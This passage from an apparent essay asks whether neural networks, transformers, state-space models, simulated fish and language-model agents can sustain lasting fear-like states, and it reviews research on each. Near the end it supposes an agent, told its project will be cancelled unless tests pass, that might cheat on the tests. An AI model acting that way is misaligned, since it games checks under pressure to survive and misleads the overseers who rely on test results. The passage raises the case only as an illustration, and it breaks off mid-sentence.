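We can separate the verbal dispute from the factual one by dropping the word "fear" and asking what each writer thinks happens in the brain.

| Author | What "fear" refers to | Can a defensive state occur without a feeling? | What produces the feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeDoux | The conscious feeling | Yes | Cortical representation of the state and situation |
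| Scarantino | "Basic fear" is the motive state | Yes | Probably a cortical representation of the state |
| Berridge | An objective process, felt or unfelt | Yes | Unsettled |
| Fanselow | The whole defense system, including experience | Yes, if an emotion can lack one component | A largely subcortical process that affects consciousness |
| Panksepp | A felt state | Not if its subcortical circuit is fully active | The subcortical circuit |

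LeDoux and Scarantino agree about most of the facts, though Scarantino is more confident that the motive state itself causes behavior. LeDoux also wants a theory of emotion to explain mainly feelings, while Scarantino wants it to explain mainly behavior. LeDoux and Panksepp would disagree even if they used the same words, because they make different claims about where feelings come from.

On LeDoux's view, finding a defensive state in a mouse, a fly or a machine does not settle whether the system feels anything. An investigator would also have to find out whether it can be aware of its own state. A robot that stored its current danger level and a description of its own body would represent its state in a very limited sense. It is unclear how much more a higher-order theory would require.

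On Panksepp's view, finding such a state in a mouse would be better evidence of feeling, because the mouse has subcortical circuits much like ours. It is unclear what the same finding would mean in a fly or an artificial network, neither of which has those circuits. If feelings depend on what a circuit does, a different circuit might also produce them, but if they depend on the biology of mammalian brains, similar behavior in a fly or a network would be weak evidence of feeling.

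Even the word "fear" may not apply to a very different system. Adolphs (2013), in *The Biology of Fear*, defines fear by its function, but thinks it would make no sense to attribute fear to an alien species without knowing a lot about its environment and how evolution worked there. Fear is a response to threats, and an observer who doesn't know what can harm an alien can't tell which of its states are defensive.

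## Can a feedforward network sustain such a state?

A threat that a machine met a minute ago can affect what it does now only if some trace of the threat remains. A strictly feedforward network retains nothing from one input to the next (section 1).

Suppose two identical robots run copies of the same feedforward network, and only one has just seen a cat. If their cameras then show identical images of a bowl of food, both robots do the same thing. A larger or better-trained network would not change this, because a feedforward network always gives the same output for the same input.

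A network that uses random numbers could make the robots act differently, but each action would have the same probability in both robots. A network that keeps learning could also respond differently, because the cat might have changed its connections. The connections would then store a trace of the cat, and the network would no longer be strictly feedforward.

While the cat is in view, the network can respond to it broadly, but only in the layers after the one that detects it. If a ten-layer network first detects the cat in layer 8, only layers 9 and 10 can respond to that detection, because the earlier layers have already run. In a rat, by contrast, neuromodulators let a threat affect even the sensory areas.

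### Giving the network a window

Engineers can give a feedforward network some access to the past by feeding it its last n inputs at once:

y(t) = f(x(t), x(t−1), …, x(t−n+1))

Suppose n is 100 and a cat appears only at step 1. The network can check its window for the most recent cat or burrow and stay cautious if that was a cat. It could also give less weight to cats seen longer ago, so that its caution fades. Through step 100, an observer who saw only the robot's behavior could not tell this network from one with a lasting internal state.

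At step 101, the window no longer includes the cat. If the window now matches that of a robot that never met a cat, the two robots must behave identically. The first robot therefore stops being cautious at that step, even if it has not reached safety. Its caution can last longer only if the window still contains other traces of the encounter, such as views from the corner where the robot hid.

In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of forgetting. An agent in a simulated world started beside a blue or green object, walked down a long corridor, and had to leave through the door of the same color. An agent with a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, did much worse as the researchers shortened its memory. An agent whose network fed its earlier results back into itself did well at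 every memory size they tried.

### Unrolling a loop

A recurrent network can keep a trace without a window, but a feedforward network can match it for a limited time. As *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains, one can make a separate copy of the recurrent network for each time step and connect the copies in a line. The latch from section 5, for example, becomes this expression for three steps:

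s(3) = H(0.6 × H(0.6 × H(u(1)) + u(2)) + u(3))

Here H gives 1 if its input is more than 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the latch starts off. The expression contains three copies of the same calculation, each inside the next, and no loop. A fourth step would need a fourth copy. To match one hour of a latch that updates ten times a second, the network would need 36,000 copies, whereas the original latch needs one unit.

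If all the inputs reach the unrolled network together, the network has a fixed-length window, with the same limits as any other window. If each input enters at its own copy as it occurs, activity from earlier inputs is still moving along the line of copies when the next one arrives. The network then carries activity over from one input to the next, so it is not strictly feedforward, even though its wiring has no loops. In both cases the state lasts only as long as the line of copies allows.

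### The unfolding argument

Some theories hold that consciousness requires recurrence. According to recurrent processing theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and consciousness begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Integrated information theory (IIT) assigns a system a quantity, φ, that depends on how its parts affect one another. A purely feedforward system has a φ of zero, so the theory implies that it is not conscious.

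These theories concern experience, which is a separate question from persistence. We can test whether a machine can sustain a defensive state by checking whether an earlier threat changes its later behavior in the right ways. An unrolled network could pass this test for an hour and still, according to IIT, have no experience.

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) argues from four premises that this is a serious problem for such theories. First, scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which ultimately rely on people's reports. Second, for any recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs. Third, no experiment can distinguish the two systems without looking inside them. Fourth, looking inside can't settle which one is conscious, because the link between brain activity and consciousness is what scientists are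 trying to discover.

If proponents of a theory accept that the feedforward copy could be conscious, they give up the claim that recurrence is necessary. If they deny it, no experiment can show that they are right. Doerig and colleagues imagine replacing the part of a person's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The person would still talk about enjoying the sound of rain. Proponents who claimed that the person no longer heard anything would be contradicting all the available evidence.

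The argument does not apply to theories that define consciousness by what a system does, including higher-order theories like LeDoux and Brown's. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version of global workspace theory, which also defines consciousness this way. In their version, each layer copies information to the next, so the information is held along the chain and other processes can use it at any point. But if LeDoux insisted that loops between brain areas were essential in themselves, the argument would apply to his theory too.

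Defenders of IIT reply that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. According to *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a SelfAwarePatterns blog post summarizing one such reply, they start from conscious experience rather than behavior and think it fair to use what we know about the inside of a human brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a related position, that two systems can run equivalent algorithms and still differ in consciousness because their physical parts affect one another differently.

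In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answer that this makes consciousness independent of anything measurable, including what people report. IIT's starting points come from reports of experience, so its proponents would have to distrust its foundations. This answer is strong against anyone who wants to test IIT on reports alone, but weaker against someone who rejects the fourth premise and thinks brain activity can also count as evidence once scientists have matched it to reports in many people.

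*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) extends the argument to theories based on function. A giant lookup table could also reproduce a system's outputs, and so could the shortest program that computes them. A theory that distinguishes these substitutes from the original faces the same objection as IIT, while a theory based only on outputs just restates the behavior it should explain.

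Hoel thinks learning avoids this problem. He cites work by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues showing that a fixed feedforward network can't always substitute for a recurrent network whose connections keep changing. Since language models don't keep learning after deployment, he concludes that they are not conscious. His conclusion assumes that a testable theory of consciousness exists. If the truth about consciousness is not fully testable, the lack of a testable theory on which language models are conscious doesn't show that they are unconscious.

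### What a transformer carries forward

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a step that processes each token separately. The top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The model selects one, and that token becomes its next input.

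Within one pass, signals travel only from lower layers to higher ones, so the pass is feedforward. But the model also keeps a key-value cache, which *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes as storing two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every past token at every layer. Attention uses the keys to find relevant tokens and the values to copy information from them.

*KV-Fold* (2026) treats this cache as a recurrent state that the model carries from one chunk of text to the next. This is reasonable, because the cache lasts and affects later processing. But if an engineer deleted a standard transformer's cache and kept the text, the model could recompute the cache and return to the same state. If the engineer also deleted a sentence about a cat before the model recomputed the cache, that sentence would have no further effect, unless later text still reflected it. A standard transformer is therefore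 also a feedforward network with a very long window.

The cache also limits which parts of the network a state can reach. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, set out the rule exactly. If h(i, ℓ) is the output of layer ℓ at token i, attention allows

h(i, ℓ) → h(j, ℓ+1), for any token j at or after i

Attention can carry a result forward to later tokens, but only to a higher layer.

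Suppose a model with 40 layers is processing a story in which someone seals the windows and then hears a hiss from the stove. The story never mentions danger, and the model first represents the danger in the output of layer 30, at token 500. At token 501, layers 31 to 40 can use that result. Layers 1 to 30 can't, because no layer can read its own output, or a higher layer's, from an earlier token. The result can therefore directly affect only a quarter of the layers at later tokens.

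Layers 1 to 30 can still use the words "sealed" and "hiss", and might infer the danger after processing more of the story, because the rule only restricts access to the conclusion. The rule also matters less if the model detects the threat in an early layer. A model that recognized the word "cat" as a threat in layer 5 could use that result in 35 later layers.

The result from layer 30 can reach the lower layers only if the model writes a token that carries it. If the model writes "danger", that word enters at the bottom of the stack at the next step, and all 40 layers can use it. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. A sentence can carry more. The model also does not have to name the danger, since a word like "hurry" would carry some information about it.

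Tirosh and colleagues cite an experiment that shows how this rule can make a model fail. Some questions require a model to find one fact and use it to find another. Sometimes the model finds the first fact in such a late layer that too few layers remain to find the second. When researchers fed the late result back into an earlier layer, they corrected up to 66 percent of these failures.

The same rule makes it hard to update a state many times when each update depends on the last. Fan and colleagues gave small transformers a series of 100 random moves on a grid and asked for the final position. The effect of "go forward" depends on the current direction and on whether the agent is at an edge, so the model has to track both. Each such update moves the result up a layer, and a long series can need more layers than the model has. Standard transformers were right 68 percent of the time, while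 the networks with feedback were always right.

Some transformers let each layer attend only to a window of recent tokens. Information can still travel further than one window, because each layer can pass it along by up to another window. With 40 layers and a window of 1,000 tokens, it could travel about 40,000 tokens, but by then it would have reached the last layer.

### A latch made of attention

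A latch avoids the problem of repeated updates because its state depends only on the latest event that set or reset it. A transformer can compute this state by attending to that event and copying its value. For example, the state is on if the latest such event was "cat appears" and off if it was "reached the burrow". Once the model has recognized the events, a single attention step is enough, however many irrelevant tokens follow the latest one.

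In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested whether transformers learn to do this reliably. Their sequences contain three instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the digit, "ignore" means the digit is irrelevant, and "read" requires the model to produce the last stored digit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", for example, the right answer is 0. If the stored digit represented a defensive state, meeting a cat would write a 1 and reaching safety would write a 0.

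The researchers trained models on sequences of 512 tokens in which 80 percent of the instructions were "ignore", then tested them on sequences with 98 percent and 10 percent "ignore" instructions. The transformers made occasional, unpredictable errors on both. A small LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, learned from a twentieth as many examples and made no errors in any of 100 training runs.

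Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers with different sizes, settings and training methods. Some changes cut the error rate at least tenfold, but only training on the rarer kinds of sequence came close to eliminating errors. Even then, only 6 of 25 models made no detectable errors. Language models with around ten billion parameters could also do the task in ordinary words after seeing some examples, but they made rare errors, which became more common in longer sequences.

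A short window can't explain all of these results. A model limited to a few recent tokens would have to guess on most reads in the sparse sequences, but the transformers were usually right. They also made errors in the dense sequences, where the last write was close by.

One probable cause is that attention spreads its weight over many tokens. Suppose the right token has a score 5 points higher than each of n irrelevant ones. The share of attention it gets is

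e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

With 10 irrelevant tokens, the relevant token gets 94 percent of the attention. With 100 it gets 60 percent, and with 1,000 only 13 percent. Making attention more selective does not fully solve this, because the model may then put most of its attention on the wrong write.

A transformer recomputes the answer at each token, so it may make such an error at one read and be right at the next. A real latch that noise turns off stays off until something turns it on again. A machine that recomputes its defensive state at each token might briefly act as if it were safe and then become cautious again without meeting another threat. The error would last only if the model wrote it down and then relied on what it had written.

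Later designs do better. *PaTH Attention* (2025) compares four ways of telling a transformer where tokens are, using very small models with one layer. These were their error rates on the flip-flop task:

| Method | Same mix as in training | Mostly "ignore" | Few "ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding, the usual method | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
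| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

With rotary encoding, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens, whereas PaTH lets every token between them change how well they match. A new write can therefore make older writes stop matching, so the difficulty that Liu and colleagues found is not a fixed limit of attention.

### State-space models

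A state-space model, such as Mamba, has no need to search its past for the latest event, because each layer carries a state from token to token. In simplified form,

h(t) = a × h(t−1) + b

where the input at step t sets a and b. When a cat appears, the model can set a to 0 and b to 1, which replaces the old state with 1. When nothing relevant happens, it can set a to 1 and b to 0, which leaves the state unchanged. When the animal reaches its burrow, it can set both to 0. If a is instead 0.98 between events, the state falls to about a third in 50 steps, as in a leaky integrator.

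Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, proved that a two-layer state space model can solve the flip-flop task at any length. They also trained a small Mamba model on Liu and colleagues' data, and it reached zero errors, even when the gaps were longer than usual.

Other work that seems to contradict this concerns harder problems. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) examines problems such as keeping track of five balls as someone repeatedly swaps them. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is right, neither transformers nor common state-space models with a fixed number of layers can do this for arbitrarily long sequences, though a simple recurrent network can. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) shows which such problems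 one class of these models can express with a given number of layers. It also reports that models with several layers often fail to learn problems in which the order of events matters. A basic defensive latch is much easier, because each new event replaces the last.

But an animal may have to return to an earlier state, as when a feeding rat hides from a cat and then goes back to its food. *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (Zhou, 2026) adds an instruction that cancels the last write and restores the one before it. A small two-layer Mamba-2 model scored 99 percent on long sequences without this instruction and 87 percent with it. After ten cancellations in a row, it scored 41 percent, which is worse than guessing. It had often learned to switch the current digit instead of recovering the old one, which works only when the two differ.

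A rat may be able to go back to its food without this ability, because its body is still short of energy and can restart the feeding state. A machine without such a continuing need would have to store what it had been doing.

### Loops and feedback

Looped language models add another kind of recurrence. According to *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026), they run the same block of layers several times to refine their internal result before producing a token. Running ten layers four times gives the model an effective depth of 40 layers.

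The loop runs within the processing of each token, and *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that these models commonly start it from zeros or random noise. The loop therefore does not itself carry anything from one token to the next, as a lasting state would require. As in any transformer, the cache carries information forward.

How far a state can spread depends on how the model uses its cache. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) explains that each round of the loop normally reads only what the same round produced for earlier tokens. If the model first detects danger at the end of the third round, only the fourth round can use that result at later tokens, just as only layers 31 to 40 could in the ordinary model.

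*Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a version of the looped model Ouro, designed to save memory, in which every round reads the final round's cache for the tokens the model has already generated. The first round at a new token can then use results from the last round at an earlier one, even if the model never wrote those results in its output.

Other designs add feedback directly. Fan and colleagues' Feedback Transformer combines the outputs of all layers at each token into one memory, which every layer can read at later tokens. Tirosh and colleagues' LIFT feeds back the model's probabilities for the next token along with the token it selects. These probabilities can carry much more than 17 bits, since they also reflect the likely alternatives to the selected token.

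For a result that first appears at an effective depth of 30 out of 40, these designs compare as follows:

| Design | Layers that can use the result at later tokens, without the model writing it |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 31–40 |
| Stack of state-space layers | 31–40, through each layer's own state |
| Looped model with a separate cache for each round | 31–40 |
| Looped model that shares its final cache | All 40, for text the model generates |
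| Feedback Transformer | All 40 |
| LIFT | All 40, if the result affects the next-token probabilities |

Tirosh and colleagues tested LIFT on a problem like the one with the five balls. A standard two-layer transformer could handle only about six steps, even after eight times the usual training. LIFT models that learned from a recurrent network's states were right 96 percent of the time after 32 steps and 65 percent after 64, although they had trained on at most 16 steps. LIFT also improved ordinary language models with up to a billion parameters.

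But LIFT processes a user's prompt in a single parallel pass and feeds its probabilities back only when it generates text. If the prompt described a gas leak, the lower layers could not use the upper layers' conclusion about the danger until the model began its reply.

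## Which artificial agents have been built with such a state?

Biologists at the University of Bergen have built simulated fish with a component they call the global organismic state, a name they took from LeDoux. Several survival circuits compete inside each fish, and the winner sets the state, which determines what the fish notices and does. The group's *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* calls this state the "fundamental state". In a later version, unlike the first, the state could persist after its causes were gone.

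### Hungry fish and frightened fish

*The emotion system promotes diversity and evolvability* (Giske, Eliassen and colleagues, 2014) describes the early version. Plankton-eating fish live in a column of water divided into 30 depths. Light near the surface helps the fish find food but also helps predators find the fish. At each of 200 steps a day, a fish stays put or moves one level up or down.

Two inherited genes, x and y, convert the strength P of a signal into the fish's response R:

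R = (P/y)^x / (1 + (P/y)^x)

The response reaches half its maximum when P equals y, and x sets how steeply it rises. The model then combines the responses that matter to each need. In simplified form,

hunger = D × (response to food + response to an empty stomach)

fear = (1 − D) × (response to predators + response to light − calming effect of nearby fish)

where D depends on the fish's genes and its body mass. The larger total sets the state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the responses add up to 0.9 for hunger and 1.0 for fear. A fish with a D of 0.6 has a hunger of 0.54 and a fear of 0.40, so it is hungry. In the same water, a fish with a D of 0.5 has a hunger of 0.45 and a fear of 0.50, so it is afraid.

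The state limits what the fish considers when it chooses a depth. A hungry fish looks for food, avoids its neighbors because they compete with it, and ignores everything else. A frightened fish avoids light, and it seeks out its neighbors because predators are less likely to take any one fish from a group.

These fish don't learn during their lives. The researchers started with 10,000 fish that had random genes and let the survivors reproduce for 20,000 generations. They did 30 runs in each of four kinds of environment.

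When a school of predators attacked one evolved population in Giske (2013), almost all the females became afraid and moved down, and few died. The males stayed hungry, kept feeding, and died in large numbers. Females in the model prefer large mates, so evolution had favored males that kept eating.

This is close to comparing the same fish with and without fear. The genes for responding to food, light and other fish pass freely between the sexes, while the genes that set D are inherited together with sex. Males and females therefore differ mainly in which state they enter, not in how they behave in each state. But predators in the model can see larger fish more easily, which may have added to male deaths.

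Populations in the same kind of environment usually evolved similar body sizes, depths and death rates, but differed widely in how often their fish were afraid. So an observer could not tell from those outcomes alone how much of their lives the fish spent in each state.

### Making the state last

The early fish recalculated its state at every step and kept nothing from the previous step except what remained in its stomach and body. It could flip back and forth between hunger and fear when the two were nearly equal. Budaev, Giske and Eliassen (2018), in *AHA*, describe a later architecture that stores the current state and its strength, which they call arousal. A master's thesis by Landsrød (2017), *Decision-making in a proximate model framework*, gives the equations for a version with four states: hunger, reproduction, fleeing and freezing.

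Let a be the arousal of the current state and b the strength of the strongest incoming need. The fish reconsiders its state only if

b − a > t(a)

where t is a threshold. If the strongest need is a different one, the fish switches to it. If it is the same one, the state continues with its arousal renewed. When the difference is below the threshold, the state also continues, but its arousal fades:

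a(n+1) = d × a(n)

One step represents about 43 seconds. Arousal halves in about ten minutes if d is 0.95, and in about three minutes if d is 0.85. If d is 0.2, arousal falls by four fifths in a single step.

The threshold is lower when arousal is high because Budaev and colleagues wanted a very hungry fish to be able to respond to a predator that suddenly appears. A strong state still resists interruption through its effect on attention. The fish weakens every signal that is irrelevant to its current state, by as much as 90 percent when arousal is high.

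The response curve can magnify this effect. Suppose a food signal has a strength of 0.6, and the fish's genes set y to 0.5 and x to 2. Without fear, the response is 0.59. If fear cuts the signal by 90 percent, to 0.06, the response falls by about 98 percent, to 0.014.

Landsrød tested both parts by changing the rate of fading and the attention filter in small groups of fish over 100 steps. Food, predators and other fish were spread evenly through the water, so lasting changes in the surroundings could not explain differences in behavior. With the usual filter and three patterns of fading, the results were:

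| Fading of arousal | Chance of switching state at each step |
|---|---|
| Slow | 3.3% |
| Intermediate | 8.8% |
| Fast | 30.0% |

If these chances were constant, a state would last about 22 minutes on average with slow fading and less than two and a half minutes with fast fading.

Without the filter, the fish reconsidered their state about as often as before, but about seven in ten reconsiderations led to a switch, however fast their arousal faded. With the filter, fish whose arousal faded slowly usually chose the same state again. The rate of fading thus controls how often a fish reconsiders, and the filter biases the evidence it then uses, so a frightened fish may stay frightened partly because it barely notices food.

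Landsrød's fish could not evolve, so the experiment does not show whether a lasting state helps them survive. Budaev and colleagues let 10,000 fish with the newer architecture evolve for 100 generations. By about the fiftieth generation, the fish were eating more than 80 percent of the available food, and predators were killing fewer of them. But this was a single short run with no comparison population that lacked the state, so the state may have contributed little to the improvement.

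### What the fish leave out

In the evolving population, a fish also predicts how each possible action would affect its own arousal, and chooses the one that should leave it least hungry or afraid. *Computational animal welfare* (Budaev, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2020) predicts from this architecture that a fish that has been hungry for a long time should tend to treat ambiguous signals as food. If it still can't find food, its arousal may fade enough for an irrelevant activity to take over briefly before hunger returns. Biologists have seen similar patterns in real animals, but other theories might predict them too.

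The architecture allows only one state at a time and cannot compromise between them. Landsrød points out that it has no state for cautious feeding, although real sticklebacks seem to feed cautiously. Hungry sticklebacks normally prefer dense swarms of prey, which take a lot of attention to hunt, but they chose sparser prey after seeing a shadow shaped like a predator. Engelke and colleagues' rats also changed some defensive responses without changing others. The simulated fish therefore have a more unified state than real animals seem to have, or than LeDoux himself has defended since 2014.

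Budaev and colleagues also argue that the architecture has every feature on one published list of the marks of consciousness. They say, for example, that a simulated fish has elementary self-awareness because it assesses its own state before acting. But the fish does this with a short calculation on a few stored numbers, much like the robot imagined in section 7 that stores its danger level. Since a program this simple can satisfy the list, we have at least as much reason to doubt the list as to think that the fish feel anything.

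The Bergen group is now working toward a digital Atlantic salmon and published the project's premises in 2024. According to the University of Bergen's *Bringing a digital fish to life*, a complete digital copy of a fish is probably impossible, but detailed models of its main parts could replace some experiments on live animals.

### PSI and MicroPsi

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner designed agents that coordinate their behavior through a few general settings, based on a theory he called PSI. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach developed the theory into a computer architecture called MicroPsi. Its agents need energy, water and an undamaged body. They also need to be able to predict events and succeed at what they try. When any of these falls below its target, the agent has an urge to restore it.

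The agent chooses a goal by multiplying the strength of each urge by the chance of satisfying it. Suppose its urge for food is 0.8 with a 50 percent chance of finding any, and its urge for water is 0.6 with a 60 percent chance. Food scores 0.40 and water scores 0.36, so the agent would normally look for food. But if it is already looking for water, that goal gets a bonus, called the selection threshold. A bonus of 0.1 raises the score for water to 0.46, so the agent keeps looking for it.

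The selection threshold is one of several modulators, settings that affect many processes at once. Another is arousal, which makes the agent more ready to act. A third is the resolution level, which sets how much detail the agent considers when it perceives, remembers and plans. When a need becomes urgent, arousal and the selection threshold rise and resolution falls. The agent then acts quickly, notices less detail, plans less carefully, and is harder to distract.

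The modulators give PSI the broadest effects of these designs, but they are not specific to one need. Severe thirst and a nearby enemy could produce much the same settings, and only the agent's goal would distinguish them. An emotion in PSI is a pattern of settings together with what the agent is concerned about, not a separate unit that could be switched on. This resembles LeDoux's combination of a specific survival circuit with more general arousal. An agent built this way can coordinate many responses without a single variable that represents fear.

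### Robots with hormones

Lola Cañamero and her colleagues have worked on robots with simulated hormones. The robots have to keep several internal quantities, such as energy and temperature, within limits. An event such as an encounter with a rival can release a hormone, which changes how strongly the robot perceives certain signals and therefore which need it acts on. In the University of Hertfordshire thesis *Emotions, Motivation-Based Action Selection and Dynamic Environments*, O’Bryne (2013) studied how emotion affects action choice in a predator–prey setting.

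A simplified robot shows how this can make a response last. Let h be the level of a hormone that a threat releases and that weakens the sight of food:

motivation to eat = need + need × sight of food × (1 − h)

If the need is 0.5 and the sight of food is 0.8, the motivation to eat is 0.9 without the hormone. Suppose the motivation to stay in a shelter is always 0.7. A calm robot leaves the shelter to eat. A threat then raises the hormone level, h, to 1, which lowers the motivation to eat to 0.5, so the robot takes shelter. If the threat disappears at once and h falls by 10 percent at each step, the robot stays in the shelter until the seventh step, when h drops below 0.5.

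The food looks the same to the robot's camera throughout, and everything else in the controller could be feedforward. But like the leaky states in section 5, the response ends once enough time has passed, whether or not the robot is safe.

### Rewards that depend on need

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The designer usually fixes how much each outcome is worth, so food is worth the same to a full agent as to a starving one. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead makes reward depend on the agent's bodily needs.

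Their theory treats the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as energy or water. As *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* explains, drive is the distance between this point and the desired set point. With two quantities and ordinary distance,

drive = √((energy shortage)² + (water shortage)²)

reward = drive before − drive after

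Suppose an agent is 30 units short of energy and 40 short of water. Its drive is √(900 + 1,600), or 50. A meal that supplies 30 units of energy reduces the drive to 40, for a reward of 10. A drink that supplies 40 units of water reduces the drive from 50 to 30, for a reward of 20, so the agent should drink first. If the agent lacked only energy, the same meal would bring a reward of 30. If it lacked nothing, the meal would take it 30 units past its energy set point, for a reward of −30.

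Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body stable. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. Reinforcement learning normally counts later rewards for less by multiplying them by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The total is then

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

which rearranges to

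D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so the only way to increase the total is to keep its future drives small.

Other researchers have since applied the idea to particular needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the appetite for salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, from 2024, combines it with deep neural networks to model long-term feeding.

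Need-dependent reward makes behavior specific to the need, because food is worth most to an agent that lacks energy. It does not by itself make the effects broad. The formula changes what the agent learns to value, but it does not directly make a hungry agent see food more clearly, remember where it last ate, or ignore other signals. A network trained on this reward might still learn to do these things.

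The formula doesn't make a state persist after its cause is gone either. A hungry agent may look for food for an hour, but only because its body is still short of energy, as with the naturally thirsty mice in section 4. Seeing a danger such as a cat doesn't move the agent's energy or water away from its set point, so the drive doesn't change. The agent might learn to avoid cats because injuries move its body away from a set point, but once the cat is out of view, neither the drive nor the reward reflects that it was there.

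A changing reward also can't explain why the sodium-depleted rats in section 1 approached the lever before they had tasted salt while depleted. An agent that stored only the lever's old value would have kept avoiding it. To approach at once, it would have to remember that the lever predicts salt and then work out what salt is worth now. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* extends the theory in this direction by describing how the brain could adjust learned values to the body's current condition.

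### How the designs compare

| Mark | Bergen fish, later version | PSI and MicroPsi | Robots with hormones | Homeostatic reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to one need | Yes | Partly; the goal is specific but the modulators are general | Depends on what releases the hormone and what it affects | Yes |
| Broad | Partly; attention and choice of action | Yes; perception, memory, planning and action | Partly; perception and choice of action | No |
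| Takes priority | Yes, one state at a time | Yes, through the selection threshold | Yes, if the hormone weakens competing signals | Partly; the agent prefers whatever reduces drive most |
| Persists after the trigger | Yes, until arousal fades or another need wins | Yes, while the urge lasts | Yes, until the hormone fades | No, except through the body's own shortages |
| Ends when the need is met | Partly; eating reduces hunger, but a state can also fade first | Yes, for bodily needs | Not usually; it fades with time | Yes; food brings no reward at the set point |

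Newer proposals often have similar components. *TEVSER*, a 2026 theory of how systems represent themselves, includes "global integrative states" that combine many signals, affect large parts of a system and influence its behavior for long periods. It identifies these states with emotions.

### Did the designers just put the state in?

A skeptic could say it is unsurprising that the Bergen group's fish have a global organismic state, because the group wrote one into its program. A programmer could equally write a fish without one, and we could not learn from either program what a network will develop when nobody designs its parts.

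This is a fair objection to using these agents as evidence about learned systems. But the agents do show that the function needs no biological material, since a few stored numbers can narrow an agent's attention, suppress competing needs, and persist after a threat has passed. The simulations also produced results that the researchers had not explicitly programmed, such as the deaths of males that stayed hungry during an attack.

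Some researchers leave more of an agent's design to simulated evolution. In 2001, Matthias Scheutz reported that states resembling fear, anger, hunger and thirst were very likely to evolve among simulated agents in certain environments. In related simulations, he found that some of these states were likely to evolve when several species competed, because the states led to behavior that benefited the agents' whole society. But the architecture already included feedback circuits that could implement such states, so the circuits themselves did not have to evolve.

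A stricter test would use a recurrent network with no emotional components and train it only on reward. There is some reason to expect such a network to develop a lasting trace of danger. If predators in a simulated world often hide nearby after leaving view, an agent that forgets them will be eaten more often. Recurrent networks can also learn to hold such information, as the small LSTM in section 8 did, although it learned from correct answers rather than reward.

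A memory of a hidden predator would not by itself be a global organismic state, because the network might use it only to choose a direction and process food as before. Nobody seems to have shown that an agent trained this way developed a state with all five marks. To show this, researchers would need to find the memory inside the network and activate it when no predator had appeared, as Allen and colleagues activated thirst neurons in sated mice. If the agent then detected food less often, stopped feeding, and stayed cautious until it reached safety, the state would have developed through training without anyone designing it.

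## Do language-model agents enter such states?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads a task, writes text, uses tools such as a code editor, and reads the results before it writes again. Suppose such an agent is repairing a program when it reads that its operator will cancel the project at five o'clock unless the tests pass. The agent might hurry, or cheat on the tests. To be in a global organismic state, it would also have to handle unrelated things differently, and keep doing so until the project was safe.

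### Where an agent could carry a state

The network's connections normally stay fixed while the agent works, so a trace of the threat has to be somewhere else. One candidate is the key-value cache, which stores results the model has computed for earlier text. Deleting the whole cache loses nothing, because the model can recompute it from the same text (section 8). But suppose an engineer deletes only the results for the cancellation message and keeps those for all the later words. The model computed the later results while it could still attend to the message, so they may contain traces of the threat even if the later words never mention it. Those traces disappear if the engineer deletes the message itself and recomputes everything after it.

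The text of the conversation, including the agent's own words, can also carry a state. If the agent responded to the message by writing "I'm running out of time", it will still read that sentence at every later step if only the message is deleted.

Written notes, like the robot's "cat nearby" file in section 1, can outlast the conversation. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, some agents replace the older part with a summary, which may omit the threat. For example, a summary that says only "three tests still fail" leaves out a five o'clock deadline.

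| Carrier | How long it can last | What clearing it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache | Usually one conversation | Nothing, if the model recomputes it from the same text |
| Text of the conversation | Until someone deletes it or it leaves the window | The threat and the agent's reactions, unless notes or a summary repeat them |
| Written notes | Across conversations | Whatever the agent would have carried into a new conversation |
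| Summary | Until another summary replaces it | Whatever it had kept from the older text |

An agent that loses all four is in the same position as a new copy, apart from any changes it has made to the outside world.

Engineers can also add a carrier of their own. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) describes agents with a stored emotional variable that changes gradually from turn to turn. In its simplest form, such an update is

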